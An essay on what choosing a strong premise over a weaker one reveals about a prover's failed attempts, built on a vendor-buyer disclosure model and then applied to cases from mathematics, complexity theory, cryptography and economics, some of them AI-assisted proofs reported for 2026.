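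If the buyer could tell these vendors apart, P(C) would be 0.54 for a vendor with a counterexample and 0.72 for one who had learned nothing. Since the buyer can't, it is 0.629 for both. Concealing a counterexample therefore raises the buyer's confidence by about 0.09, and a vendor who learned nothing loses about as much because they can't prove it.

The average is still 0.629, because whether vendors ever find counterexamples does not affect how often S appears when W yields C.

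### Why S costs an able vendor more

Rappoport asks which beliefs about a sender's evidence make an audience more sceptical. Rappoport says that one belief has "more evidence" than another if, whenever type A can imitate type B, the probability of A divided by the probability of B is at least as high under the first belief as under the second.

By Theorem 1 of the paper, an audience with the first belief then responds to every type of sender no more favourably than an audience with the second, whatever the audience's preferences. The converse also holds when both beliefs give positive probability to the same types, so a belief that is worse for the sender in all these cases must have more evidence in the defined sense. It isn't enough for the audience to expect more evidence in a looser sense, such as a higher average number of pieces.

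The theorem applies only to the equilibrium that is best for the audience. Rappoport defends this restriction by citing Hart, Kremer and Perry, who showed that if the sender has a small probability of being honest, the only possible outcome is arbitrarily close to the audience's best equilibrium.

An able vendor has a 0.72 probability of settling whether W yields C, while a weak one has a 0.1 probability. A vendor who has either a proof of C from W or a counterexample can imitate one who has neither.

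| What the vendor has | Able vendor | Weak vendor |
|---|---|---|
| A proof from W | 0.432 | 0.06 |
| A counterexample | 0.288 | 0.04 |
| Neither | 0.280 | 0.90 |

Dividing each of the first two rows by the third gives about 1.54 and 1.03 for the able vendor, but 0.07 and 0.04 for the weak one. The buyer's belief about the able vendor is therefore based on more evidence, and the theorem implies that S cannot get the able vendor a better response. The response is worse. After seeing S, the buyer puts P(C) at 0.629 if the vendor is able and 0.712 if the vendor is weak, although both may have presented an identical proof.

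Testimony provides a similar case. In 2007 Alberto Gonzales, then US Attorney General, said sixty-four times at a Senate hearing that he could not recall. Hummel and colleagues write that even senators of his own party were perplexed, because he had a reputation for a superb memory. The same answers from a notoriously forgetful witness would have been less suspicious.

Rappoport's theorem implies that a sender prefers an audience that expects less evidence. An able vendor about to present S would therefore like the buyer to think it less able, at least for the moment. But the vendor also wants a reputation for competence because that helps it sell systems, and this reputation puts it at a greater disadvantage when it presents S.

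### When the better proof is costly to present

A proof from W might take the buyer's engineers weeks to check, or describe a scheduling method that competitors would like to copy. Verrecchia (2001), in *Essays on Disclosure*, restates a 1983 model in which disclosure has a fixed cost. Managers disclose only news above a threshold, which rises with the cost, and they disclose everything if the cost is zero.

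Suppose each of Grossman's boxes is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100, and a label costs as much as ten apples. Sellers with more than twenty apples will label their boxes. The unlabelled boxes then hold ten apples on average, so a seller with exactly twenty ends up with the value of ten apples with or without a label.

Verrecchia observes that doubt about whether the manager has any information works like a disclosure cost, because both give the audience another explanation for the manager's silence. For the vendor, the cost lowers p and the doubt lowers t or f.

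But the cost doesn't determine p by itself. Suppose the vendor's payoff is the buyer's probability for C, minus a cost c if the vendor presents the proof from W. Presenting S is free, and t × f is again 0.72. A proof from W always takes P(C) to 0.84. The buyer's response to S depends on p, the share of vendors with a proof from W whom the buyer expects to present it. The gain from presenting W is the gap of 0.30 between the two values of P(C), multiplied by the probability, after S, that W does not yield C:

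gain = 0.30 × 0.4 / (1 − 0.6 × 0.72p) = 0.12 / (1 − 0.432p).

| Share expected to present W (p) | P(C) after S | Gain from presenting W |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.720 | 0.120 |
| 58% | 0.680 | 0.160 |
| 90% | 0.644 | 0.196 |
| All | 0.629 | 0.211 |

Whatever the buyer expects, every vendor who has a proof from W will present it if c is below 0.12, and none will if c is above 0.211. Between these values, both patterns are stable. Suppose c is 0.16. If buyers expect to see W whenever a vendor has the proof, a vendor would lose 0.211 by withholding it. This is more than c, so vendors present the proof and the buyers' expectation is correct. If buyers expect everyone to present S, a vendor would gain only 0.12 by presenting a proof from W, so vendors withhold it and that expectation is also correct. In the second case, the buyer learns nothing from S about whether W yields C.

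In this range, therefore, the inference is sound only where provers have a norm of using the weakest credible premise they can. Two buyers could see the same proof from equally skilled vendors with the same costs and be right to draw different conclusions, because only one of them works in an industry with that norm. Without the norm, the able vendor is also no longer at a disadvantage, since P(C) is 0.72 whoever presents S.

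At a cost of 0.16, the norm survives only if buyers expect more than about 58% of the vendors who have a proof from W to present it. At 60%, the gain slightly exceeds the cost, so more vendors will present W. At 50%, the gain is 0.153, which is below the cost, so vendors will start to drop W. If costs differ between vendors, it can also be stable for only some of them to present W. The p = 0.9 in the earlier calculations would be stable if nine vendors in ten had costs below 0.196.

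In *False Modesty*, Harbaugh and To (2017) found that initial behaviour also affects the outcome in a game where disclosure is free. Their audience has some private information about the sender, so the weakest senders with good news have the most reason to boast, and boasting can look bad. Disclosure and silence can both be stable, and which prevails depends on how many good senders disclose at the start. Harbaugh and To suggest that this could explain lasting cultural differences, such as the traditional use of full academic titles in Germany and of understatement in England. In their own data from economics departments in one US state, 33 of 121 faculty members at universities without doctoral programmes used a title in their voicemail greeting, compared with only 6 of 128 at universities with them. A proof from W can't make a vendor look bad in this way, because it establishes that W yields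 C whatever the buyer thinks of the vendor's motives. The two patterns therefore have a different cause here, but they are self-sustaining in both cases.

Buyers benefit from the norm at vendors' expense. The buyer's probability for C averages 0.72 with or without the norm, by conservation of expected evidence. With the norm, 43.2% of vendors pay 0.16, which averages 0.069 across all vendors. Vendors as a group would therefore do better if they could all agree in advance to present S. Verrecchia makes a similar point about managers, who often do better by committing to a disclosure policy before they know the news than by deciding afterwards.

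The norm is also harder to sustain among weak provers. With t × f = 0.1, the gain from presenting W never exceeds 0.128. If c is 0.16, a weak vendor who finds a proof from W will withhold it, because the buyer hardly expected it and so hardly penalises S. The gain is also small when the buyer is already nearly sure that W yields C. With d = 0.9 and an able vendor, the gain is 0.03 without the norm and 0.085 with it, so a moderate cost is enough to stop the vendor from presenting W in the case where it seems the most obvious premise to use.

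### When the vendor decides whether to look

The vendor also chooses how hard to look for a better proof, and the buyer usually can't observe this. Suppose presenting W is free again, so p = 1, and a vendor who looks for a proof finds it with probability 0.8 if it exists. Looking costs k, in the same units as c.

If the buyer could see whether a vendor tried, no vendor would pay anything to try, because trying would not change P(C) on average. P(C) would stay at 0.72 if the vendor did not try. If the vendor did, P(C) would have a 0.48 chance of rising to 0.84 and a 0.52 chance of falling to 0.609, which also averages 0.72.

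Vendors have an incentive to look when the buyer can't see whether they did. If the buyer expects every vendor to look, S leaves P(C) at 0.609 even for a vendor who secretly didn't. Looking raises that vendor's average from 0.609 to 0.72, so it is worth up to 0.111. If the buyer expects nobody to look, S leaves P(C) at 0.72, and looking is worth only 0.48 × 0.12, or 0.058. For k between 0.058 and 0.111, there are again two stable patterns: one in which all vendors look and S is strong evidence of failure, and one in which t is zero and S is no evidence at all.

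A vendor may therefore pay for a search even though it would prefer to be able to commit to not searching. With k = 0.08, vendors who are expected to search average 0.64, whereas a vendor who could visibly commit to not searching would keep 0.72. Verrecchia reports similar findings about managers, including a model by Pae (1999) in which they pay to acquire information so that they can disclose it if it is favourable. Requiring vendors to report every attempt would make S easier to interpret, but it would also remove the reason to search, because the search would be visible.

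Escudé (2024), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, studies hidden search in general. The sender and receiver start with the same information about a state that is either high or low. The sender can then investigate it in any way, unobserved and free of charge, but faces limits on what it can claim afterwards. The sender can prove news better than the prior if some available message, even on its most sceptical reading, would leave the sender better off than if nobody had learned anything. In that case, in every equilibrium the receiver learns exactly what the sender found, and the sender can influence the receiver only by choosing what to remain ignorant of. Otherwise, there is an equilibrium in which the sender learns and reveals nothing, and no other equilibrium is better for the sender.

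For a vendor who cares only about making the sale, this condition depends on how confident the buyer needs to be. Suppose looking for a proof from W is free and the buyer will purchase if P(C) is at least 0.8. S can't bring P(C) above 0.72, but a proof from W brings it to 0.84, so every vendor looks for one, and a vendor who presents S has looked and failed. If the buyer will purchase at 0.7, S may be enough for the sale. There is then an equilibrium in which no vendor looks for a proof from W, and the buyer can infer from S only that the vendor didn't need a weaker premise.

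## What else explains a strong premise, and what does mathematics show?

A vendor who presents S because S is enough for the sale hasn't failed at anything. A strong premise can also appear in several other ways without a failed attempt behind it, or after a failure that is little evidence that W doesn't yield C. Each lowers at least one of the three chances that make up q: that the vendor tries W if W yields C (t), finds the proof (f) and presents it (p).

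The vendor may never have thought of W, and that possibility lowers t. This is unlikely with request rates, but in a young field people miss premises that look obvious ten years later.

The proof from W may be long. If requests never come close together, the vendor can reason about one at a time, but if ten can arrive in a second, the proof has to cover every order in which they might queue. A vendor who has such a proof may decide that the buyer's engineers will never finish reading it, which lowers p. Length also lowers f, because long proofs are harder to find, and it lowers t if the vendor expects the proof to be long.

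The audience may already accept S, as with the single slow sensor. The vendor then has no reason to look for or show a proof from W, so t and p both fall. If the vendor has misjudged the audience, the buyer will find S suspicious even though nothing went wrong in the proving.

S may be the field's convention. Suppose every published result about such systems uses a standard traffic model in which requests are at least a second apart, and the vendor's proof cites several of these results. Proving C from W would then mean reworking those results. This mainly lowers t, but it also lowers p a little because an unconventional proof takes more explaining.

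Finally, S may yield further results that the vendor wants. If requests are a second apart, perhaps the processor can't overheat either, and a single proof from S covers both deadlines and temperature. A vendor who also has a proof of C from W might not bother to present it, which lowers p. (Economists have a relative of the long proof, tractability, which is their word for choosing assumptions that make a model solvable.)

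The table shows how each explanation might change the buyer's update. The starting values are the same as before (t = 0.9, f = 0.8, p = 0.9 and d = 0.6), and the changed values are invented for illustration.

| Explanation | Changed values | q | Probability that W yields C, after seeing S |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | none | 0.648 | 0.35 |
| Never thought of W | t = 0.1 | 0.072 | 0.58 |
| Proof from W is long | f = 0.4, p = 0.3 | 0.108 | 0.57 |
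| Audience accepts S | t = 0.3, p = 0.5 | 0.120 | 0.57 |
| Convention | t = 0.2, p = 0.7 | 0.112 | 0.57 |
| S yields further results | p = 0.5 | 0.360 | 0.49 |

If only f is low, the vendor probably did try W and fail, and the buyer's only mistake is to conclude that W does not yield C. If t or p is low, however, the vendor may not have failed at all.

An excuse of this kind is available for almost any prover, so it helps to check what else the excuse would predict. If convention explains S, the same people should assume S even where everyone knows that W is enough, so convention is a poor explanation if they drop S whenever they can. Mathematics is a good place to try this because the proofs are public, the record is long, and mathematicians get more credit for theorems with weaker premises, which keeps p high. In several of the cases below, W is the ordinary axioms with no unproved premise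 added.

### Universes and Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, along with a companion paper he wrote with Richard Taylor. The proof relies on the algebraic geometry of Alexander Grothendieck, whose seminar volumes assume that every set belongs to a universe. A universe is a set so large that the usual operations on its members, such as collecting all the subsets of a member, always produce sets that are also members.

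This is a strong premise. The standard axioms of set theory, called ZFC, all hold inside an uncountable universe, so the existence of one would show that ZFC is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that it cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that such a universe exists. Taken literally, the work behind Wiles's proof relies on ZFC plus universes to derive a fact about whole numbers, though ZFC alone would have been easier to believe.

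Grothendieck wanted universes so that geometers could handle enormous collections, such as all the sheaves on a space, as if they were ordinary sets. Later authors cited his theorems and inherited the premise, usually without thinking about it. Number theorists had not tried to manage with ZFC and failed, as a reader who applied the inference mechanically would conclude. The Stacks Project, a collaborative reference work on algebraic geometry, builds its tools in ZFC without universes.

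In 2010 the philosopher and logician Colin McLarty examined what the published proof of Fermat's Last Theorem assumes and how much of that the argument uses. In 2020 he rebuilt all the theorems of Grothendieck's seminar volumes in finite-order arithmetic, a system far weaker than ZFC that has whole numbers, sets of whole numbers, sets of those sets, and so on up to any finite level. The logician Angus Macintyre has sketched reasons to think that Wiles's argument can be carried out in Peano arithmetic, which has no sets, but nobody has written out a full proof of this kind.

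Here t was low because of convention, and p was low because the audience didn't mind the premise. Hardly anybody had tried weaker premises, so the strong premise showed nothing about earlier attempts.

### Primes and the generalized Riemann hypothesis

Number theorists have treated another strong premise, the Riemann hypothesis, differently. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread among the whole numbers. The hypothesis is that all the zeros except some well-understood ones have real part 1/2. Dirichlet L-functions play the same role for the primes in a sequence such as 7, 17, 27, 37. There are infinitely many of these functions, each belonging to a modulus (here 10) and a "character" of that modulus. The generalized Riemann hypothesis extends the claim to all of them. *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (Hindustan Times, 2026)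 reports that mathematicians produced many proofs that worked only if the Riemann hypothesis was true.

Gary Miller's 1976 primality test is one of the best known. It tests an odd number n by writing n − 1 as a power of two times an odd number r and choosing a base a between 2 and n − 1. It then computes the remainder of aʳ on division by n and squares repeatedly to get the remainders of a²ʳ, a⁴ʳ and so on, stopping before the exponent reaches n − 1. If n is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is n − 1. If neither happens for some base, n is composite.

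Every odd composite number has such a base, but a test that had to search most of the bases would be useless. The generalized Riemann hypothesis implies that one exists below 2(ln n)². Eric Bach supplied the constant 2 in 1990. For a hundred-digit number, a computer would have to try at most about 106,000 bases, which it can do quickly.

Readers had little to infer about weaker premises, because Miller's paper also showed how far he had got without the strong one. It gave a second method that needed no hypothesis and took about n to the power 1/7 steps, or some 10¹⁴ for a hundred-digit number. In 1980 Michael Rabin did without the strong premise by slightly weakening the conclusion. At least three quarters of the bases expose a composite number, so a few picked at random will almost certainly include one that does, whereas Miller's test was certain to find one if the premise held.

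In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena proved the full conclusion, that there is a fast test that uses no randomness and makes no errors, without any unproved premise. They replaced Miller's search for a base with a different idea. When a and n have no common factor, n is prime exactly when (x + a)ⁿ and xⁿ + a agree as polynomials modulo n. Multiplying out (x + a)ⁿ would take far too long, so they showed that comparing remainders after division by a polynomial of much lower degree is enough, for a modest number of values of a. The premise was a correct sign that nobody could do without it in 1976, but not that the conclusion depended on it.

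The ternary Goldbach problem is to show that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. In 1923, G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood proved this for all sufficiently large odd numbers, assuming only that the zeros of Dirichlet L-functions all have real part at most some fixed number below 3/4. This assumption is weaker than the generalized Riemann hypothesis. So mathematicians in this field weakened their premises when they saw how, and the use of the hypothesis in later papers is hard to attribute to habit alone.

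Ivan Vinogradov removed the premise in 1937, but again only for sufficiently large numbers, and in 1989 the best threshold was still about 10⁴³⁰⁰⁰, too high for a computer to check everything below it. In 1997 Jean-Marc Deshouillers, Gove Effinger, Herman te Riele and Dmitrii Zinoviev covered every odd number above 5 by assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis. This lowered the threshold to 10²⁰, and a computer could deal with the remaining numbers. A reader in 1997 could correctly infer that nobody knew how to cover all these numbers without the hypothesis.

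Harald Helfgott completed the proof of the weak Goldbach conjecture in 2013 by proving it for all odd numbers above 10²⁷, after he and David Platt had checked the smaller ones by computer. The proof still uses part of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, but it needs the zeros to lie where the hypothesis places them only for moduli up to a few hundred thousand and only up to a limited height, which Platt had verified by computation. This weaker premise was enough to reach the conclusion, but few people in 1997 would have named it as the obvious one to try.

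### Cutting networks in two

The clearest example of the inference comes from the theory of computation, where nearly everyone grants the premise that P ≠ NP. P is the class of problems that algorithms can solve in polynomial time, which here means fast. NP is the class of problems whose solutions they can check fast. In a 2019 poll of the field by William Gasarch, 88% of respondents thought the two classes differ. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for everything in NP.

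Max-Cut is the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a fast algorithm that always achieves at least 0.878 of the maximum number of links. Two years later Johan Håstad showed that guaranteeing more than 16/17 of the maximum, about 0.941, is NP-hard. For ratios between 0.878 and 0.941, researchers had neither an algorithm nor a proof of hardness.

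Subhash Khot, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and Ryan O'Donnell settled that range in 2004 by assuming the Unique Games Conjecture, which Khot had proposed in 2002. In a unique game, every point of a network must get one of k colours, and each link has a rule under which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. If some colouring obeys all the rules, you can find it easily by trying each colour on one point and following the links. The conjecture concerns games where no colouring is perfect. Under the conjecture, for any small fraction ε, if there are enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some colouring breaks at most a fraction ε of the rules from games in which every colouring breaks all but a fraction ε. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains more plainly that the problem can be extremely hard even for someone willing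 to accept a poor approximation.

Let C be the claim that no fast algorithm guarantees more than 0.879 of the best cut. The Unique Games Conjecture doesn't imply C by itself, because NP-hard problems would have fast algorithms if P equalled NP. So S is "P ≠ NP, and the Unique Games Conjecture holds", W is "P ≠ NP", and S entails W, as the definition of strength requires. S was much harder to believe than W. According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz never doubted the conjecture, but many of her colleagues did. The doubters had grounds, since in 2010 Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer found an algorithm for unique games that was faster than many people had thought possible.

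None of the rival explanations fits. Håstad's theorem was a famous attempt from W, so t was 1 for the whole field. The audience did not accept S. The authors also did not habitually keep premises they could drop. Their 2004 paper relied on a further conjecture, Majority Is Stablest, but Mossel, O'Donnell and Krzysztof Oleszkiewicz soon proved it, and the journal version used it as a theorem. A reader would have been right to conclude that experts had tried to get 0.878 from P ≠ NP and had got stuck at 16/17.

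That reader would have been wrong to conclude that P ≠ NP doesn't yield C. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture by an unpublished model, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. S and W are therefore equivalent, and P ≠ NP yields C. Moshkovitz found that the same release also contains direct proofs of optimal NP-hardness for Max-Cut, and for all problems of satisfying as many constraints as possible, that bypass the conjecture. P ≠ NP would therefore have been enough even if nobody had proposed the conjecture. As Fortnow (2026) points out in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, P ≠ NP is still open. C therefore remains conditional, but on the premise that people believed all along.

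Suppose a reader in 2004 gave a probability of 0.5 that W yields C, and took t and p to be 1. The use of S would have lowered that probability to 0.09 if the reader set f, the chance that such experts would find an existing proof, at 0.9, but only to 0.41 if the reader set f at 0.3. The history favours the lower f. Moshkovitz told Aaronson that the new proof was built on a bizarre recursive code unlike those the field had been using, and Dor Minzer, a leading expert on the conjecture, first heard rumours of the proof in September 2026 from friends who asked whether Minzer was close to one.

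Something similar had happened two months earlier with the closest vector problem, the problem of finding the point of a regular grid nearest to a given target. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) lists among OpenAI's results that summer a proof that even approximate answers are hard to find, one that does not assume the unique-games-like conjecture that such a result had seemed to need.

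### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis discharges

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. To discharge a premise is to prove it, so that results derived from it no longer depend on assuming it. The number of conditional theorems that the proof made unconditional depends on which version of the Riemann hypothesis each theorem assumed.

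unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains that the proof covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, with all moduli and characters, but not wider families of L-functions. It also reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the five main theorems rest on Lean's three standard axioms and no unproved assumption. Miller's test and the 1997 Goldbach proof need the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, so both are now unconditional.

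A proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis would give a second proof of the weak Goldbach conjecture, which Helfgott has already proved without it. It would add more in Miller's case. Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena proved that a fast primality test exists, but not that Miller's is one. If the hypothesis were proved, testing every base up to 2(ln n)² would also be a proven method, and it is considerably faster than theirs.

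Other conditional theorems remain conditional. In 1927 Emil Artin conjectured that if a whole number a is neither −1 nor a perfect square, there are infinitely many primes for which the powers of a leave every nonzero remainder when divided by the prime. Christopher Hooley proved this in 1967 by assuming the Riemann hypothesis for the zeta functions of certain number fields, which are larger number systems that contain the fractions. Alpöge's proof does not cover those functions. In the announcement Zvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge expects the method to reach this "Extended" hypothesis with more time. Miller also wrote "Extended Riemann Hypothesis" but meant the Dirichlet functions, so readers have to check which functions a paper's premise covers.

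Many authors who assumed the full hypothesis also needed less than all of it. By October 2026, OpenAI's model had proved a quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which excludes zeros from a strip of fixed width but doesn't require them to lie on the line at 1/2. The blogger Zvi (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that this is enough for many purposes, including computing square roots modulo a prime quickly without randomness. The usual method needs one number that is not a square modulo the prime. Half of all candidates qualify, so random guessing soon finds one, but a method without randomness needs a guarantee that a small one exists. Both the full hypothesis and the quasi-Riemann hypothesis provide that guarantee, though the quasi-Riemann hypothesis gives a worse bound on how small the number is.

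People assumed the whole hypothesis because a strip, though weaker, was hardly easier to believe. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told the Hindustan Times that quasi-Riemann was a colossal shock and that he had never expected to see it proved in his lifetime. A reader willing to grant the strip would usually have granted the line as well. When S and W are about equally credible, an author gains nothing from the extra work of using W, so the use of S is not evidence that the author tried W and failed.

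Universes appear again in the Lean proof. Mario Carneiro showed in 2019 that Lean's logic is about as strong as ZFC together with any finite number of universes. Taken literally, the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis therefore has a stronger foundation than most mathematicians would say they need. That extra strength comes from the tool's conventions, as it did with Fermat, and gives no reason to suspect that anyone tried to prove the hypothesis in ZFC and failed.

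### A strong premise that was false

In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each an "or" of at most three variables or their negations. Under the hypothesis, the time that even the fastest algorithm needs grows exponentially with n. This is stronger than P ≠ NP, which would allow 3-SAT to have an algorithm slower than any polynomial but far faster than exponential. As Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) recounts, researchers then wrote hundreds of papers showing that, if the hypothesis is true, some other problem can't be solved faster than a stated bound. They used the hypothesis because nobody could get such bounds from P ≠ NP.

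On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis, and Anthropic published another hours later. OpenAI's algorithm also counts the solutions exactly in less than exponential time, and counting solutions is generally harder than finding out whether any exist.

For some of those papers, the conclusion is false as well as the premise. The hypothesis implied that it takes exponential time to decide whether a network of n points has a three-colouring, in which linked points always get different colours. But one can describe a colouring with 3n true-or-false variables, one for each point and colour. The conditions are that each point has at least one of the three colours and that linked points share none, and each condition involves at most three variables. An algorithm that solves 3-SAT in less than exponential time can therefore decide three-colouring in less than exponential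 time too, so this C is false. If P ≠ NP is true, it cannot imply C, because a true premise never implies a false conclusion. A reader who inferred from the strong premise that the weaker one was not enough would have been right in this case.

Paturi expects the research built on the hypothesis to survive, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*. Theorems of the form "if S, then C" are still valid, and the techniques for turning one problem into another still work. But once P(S) is zero, the inequality P(C) ≥ P(S) gives no support for C.

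Ryan Williams of MIT had doubted an even stronger version, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which the general satisfiability problem takes very nearly 2ⁿ steps. He doubted it at first because related problems had turned out to have faster algorithms. In an interview reproduced in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, Williams describes spending years trying to refute it and failing completely. He came to think it hardly mattered whether the hypothesis was true, but he kept assuming it was false because that led to good ideas and to solutions of other problems. The strong version implies the ordinary one, so the refutation of the ordinary version also refuted the strong one.

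### Proving that nothing weaker will do

In a few areas there are proofs that a premise is necessary, so nobody has to guess from failed attempts. Reverse mathematics, which Harvey Friedman began in the 1970s, is the study of which axioms a theorem needs. It usually starts from a weak system called RCA₀, which guarantees roughly the sets of whole numbers whose membership a computer could decide. The stronger system ACA₀ also guarantees every set definable using "for all whole numbers" and "for some whole number", even if a computer could not decide its membership.

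By the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence. In the textbook proof, we cut an interval containing the sequence in half, keep a half that contains infinitely many terms, and repeat. No algorithm can determine in general which half that is, so the proof uses ACA₀. Would a weaker premise be enough to prove the theorem?

To find out, logicians run the argument backwards. They add the theorem to RCA₀ as a premise and derive the axiom of ACA₀ from it, a step called a reversal. It is enough to show that if g is a function on the whole numbers that never repeats a value, the set of its values exists. A computer can list g(0), g(1), g(2) and so on, but if 5 hasn't appeared yet, it may have no way to know whether to keep waiting. Consider the sums

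cₙ = 1/2^g(0) + 1/2^g(1) + … + 1/2^g(n).

The sums increase and stay below 2, so by the theorem they have a limit c. Suppose we list values of g until the sum is less than 1/32 below c. If 5 were still to come, it would add 1/32 and push the sum past c. So if 5 hasn't appeared by then, it never will. The same argument works for any number k, with 1/2^k in place of 1/32, so c determines which numbers are values of g.

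Given RCA₀, then, the theorem and the axiom of ACA₀ are equivalent, so any premise that yields the theorem also yields the axiom. A reversal therefore shows that, given the base system, no weaker premise would have been enough to prove the theorem. For example, logicians have studied a natural weaker candidate, weak König's lemma, which says that every infinite tree with at most two branches at each fork contains an infinite path, and they know that it does not yield the theorem. Because weaker premises provably fail here, the author's choice of premise is no reason for suspicion.

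Cryptographers have something similar but weaker. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert. Cryptographers can use any one-way function to build encryption for people who already share a key, as well as digital signatures. Key agreement, in which two strangers settle on a secret while an eavesdropper hears every message, has so far required stronger premises, such as the difficulty of particular problems in number theory. A reader might well infer that people tried to get key agreement from one-way functions alone and failed.

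Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich explained the failure in 1989. They imagined a world in which everyone can consult a random permutation, a scrambled table that is one-way because nobody can do better than look up entries. Computation in this world is otherwise so powerful that P equals NP. They proved that an eavesdropper there can always recover the secret with a reasonable number of look-ups. Since one-way functions exist in this world but key agreement does not, no proof that would remain valid there can derive key agreement from one-way functions.

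Most cryptographic proofs would remain valid there, because they are black-box proofs, which use the one-way function only by feeding it inputs and reading its outputs. The result doesn't rule out a proof that examines the function's code, since a random table has no short code to examine. Suppose a verifier gave a probability of 0.5 that one-way functions yield key agreement by a black-box proof, 0.1 that they yield it only by some other kind, and 0.4 that they don't yield it. Ruling out a black-box proof leaves 0.1 against 0.4, so the probability that they yield it falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

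The exception has mattered in practice. In identity-based encryption, a person's e-mail address can serve as their public key. Dan Boneh and Matthew Franklin built a practical scheme in 2001 from an assumption about special groups with an operation called a pairing. Later separations indicated that black-box methods, the kind people were used to, could not replace this assumption with the older and simpler Diffie–Hellman assumption, which needs no pairing. In 2017 Nico Döttling and Sanjam Garg made the replacement with a method that was not black-box. They wrote the cryptographic operations themselves into scrambled circuits, which requires having the operations' code.

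### From "not found" to "does not follow"

For Miller's test, the Goldbach problem and Max-Cut, a reader could correctly infer from the strong premise that nobody had a proof from a weaker one, but not that no such proof existed. Those proofs were found 26, 16 and 22 years later, respectively. The earlier provers were able people with every reason to drop the premise, and the ideas they lacked were not always unfamiliar. Keating remarked that the proof of quasi-Riemann uses many things people had toyed with but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt on an Erdős problem that had stood for eight decades. Litt suspects that famous problems with fairly short solutions survive partly because researchers hold on to unhelpful assumptions, such as Erdős's own belief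 that the conjecture was true.

These cases can't show how often the step to "does not follow" fails, because they are far from a random sample. People remember Miller's premise because somebody later removed it. It is also easier to settle that a weaker premise is enough than that it isn't. A single proof can show that W yields C, but showing that it doesn't takes a reversal, a specially built world like Impagliazzo and Rudich's, or a refutation of C, and for most pairs of premise and conclusion nobody has any of these. Most cases where the weaker premise really is too weak are therefore still open problems, and nobody can count them.

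They also don't give a usable estimate of q. The method suggested earlier was to collect results eventually proved from the weaker premise and count how often the original prover had already presented that proof. Among famous conditional theorems the count is zero, but only because a theorem makes that list if its original proof used the strong premise. An unbiased count would have to include papers that used the weaker premise from the start, and few readers of such a paper learn that a stronger premise was the alternative.

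The cases show that f can be small for a whole community of experts over decades. In a field where proofs are hard to find, then, even a well-founded inference that the prover failed should change d only moderately. The buyer's problem may be easier, because whether ten requests a second can make a control system late is a narrower question than the hardness of Max-Cut, and competent engineers often settle such questions. A single recorded burst that makes the system miss a deadline would also prove that W does not yield C.

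## What does the choice of assumptions reveal in economics and statistics?

Mathematicians give more credit for a theorem with a weaker premise. Economists can't apply this standard so strictly, because every economic model leaves out most of the economy. They also argue about actual banks and wages, often to influence policy, so readers have to judge whether an assumption is true as well as why the author chose it.

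### Assumptions picked for their conclusion

Empirical researchers consider it a serious offence to keep the data that support a result and drop the rest. In *Camaleones* (published in English as *Chameleons* in 2020), Pfleiderer (2014) describes the same practice with assumptions and calls it theoretical cherry picking. A theorist starts from a conclusion, such as that some policy is optimal, and asks what one would have to assume to reach it. A reasonably skilled theorist can usually find such assumptions, but if any will do, they may well be ones that hardly anybody believes. We therefore learn almost nothing about the world from the mere existence of a model with that conclusion.

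Pfleiderer says theorists may pick assumptions this way without noticing, and he does not accuse them of dishonesty. Working backwards can also be useful. In 1958 Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller identified conditions under which how much a firm borrows does not affect its value. Economists can start from those conditions when they look for reasons why borrowing does matter.

Pfleiderer calls an argument that certain results follow from certain assumptions a "bookshelf model" if it doesn't claim that the assumptions hold anywhere. Pfleiderer wants such a model to pass a real-world filter before anyone applies it. To pass, its assumptions must be reasonable given what we already know, and it must not omit anything we have good reason to think important. A model becomes a "chameleon" when people draw practical conclusions from it but, when someone questions the assumptions, reply that it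 is only a theoretical exercise.

One of Pfleiderer's examples is a 2012 paper by Harry DeAngelo and René Stulz, *Why High Leverage Is Optimal for Banks*. In their model, banks create value by supplying deposits that customers can withdraw at any time. The model leaves out taxes, deposit insurance and conflicts of interest, and in its main version the bank's assets carry no risk. Under these assumptions, a bank should fund itself entirely with deposits. Pfleiderer compares this to an imaginary paper proving that people should drink alcohol whenever they are awake, using a model that includes the pleasure of drinking but excludes liver disease and drunk driving. In 2013 *The Economist* cited the DeAngelo and Stulz result in an article arguing that making banks hold more capital is not always prudent.

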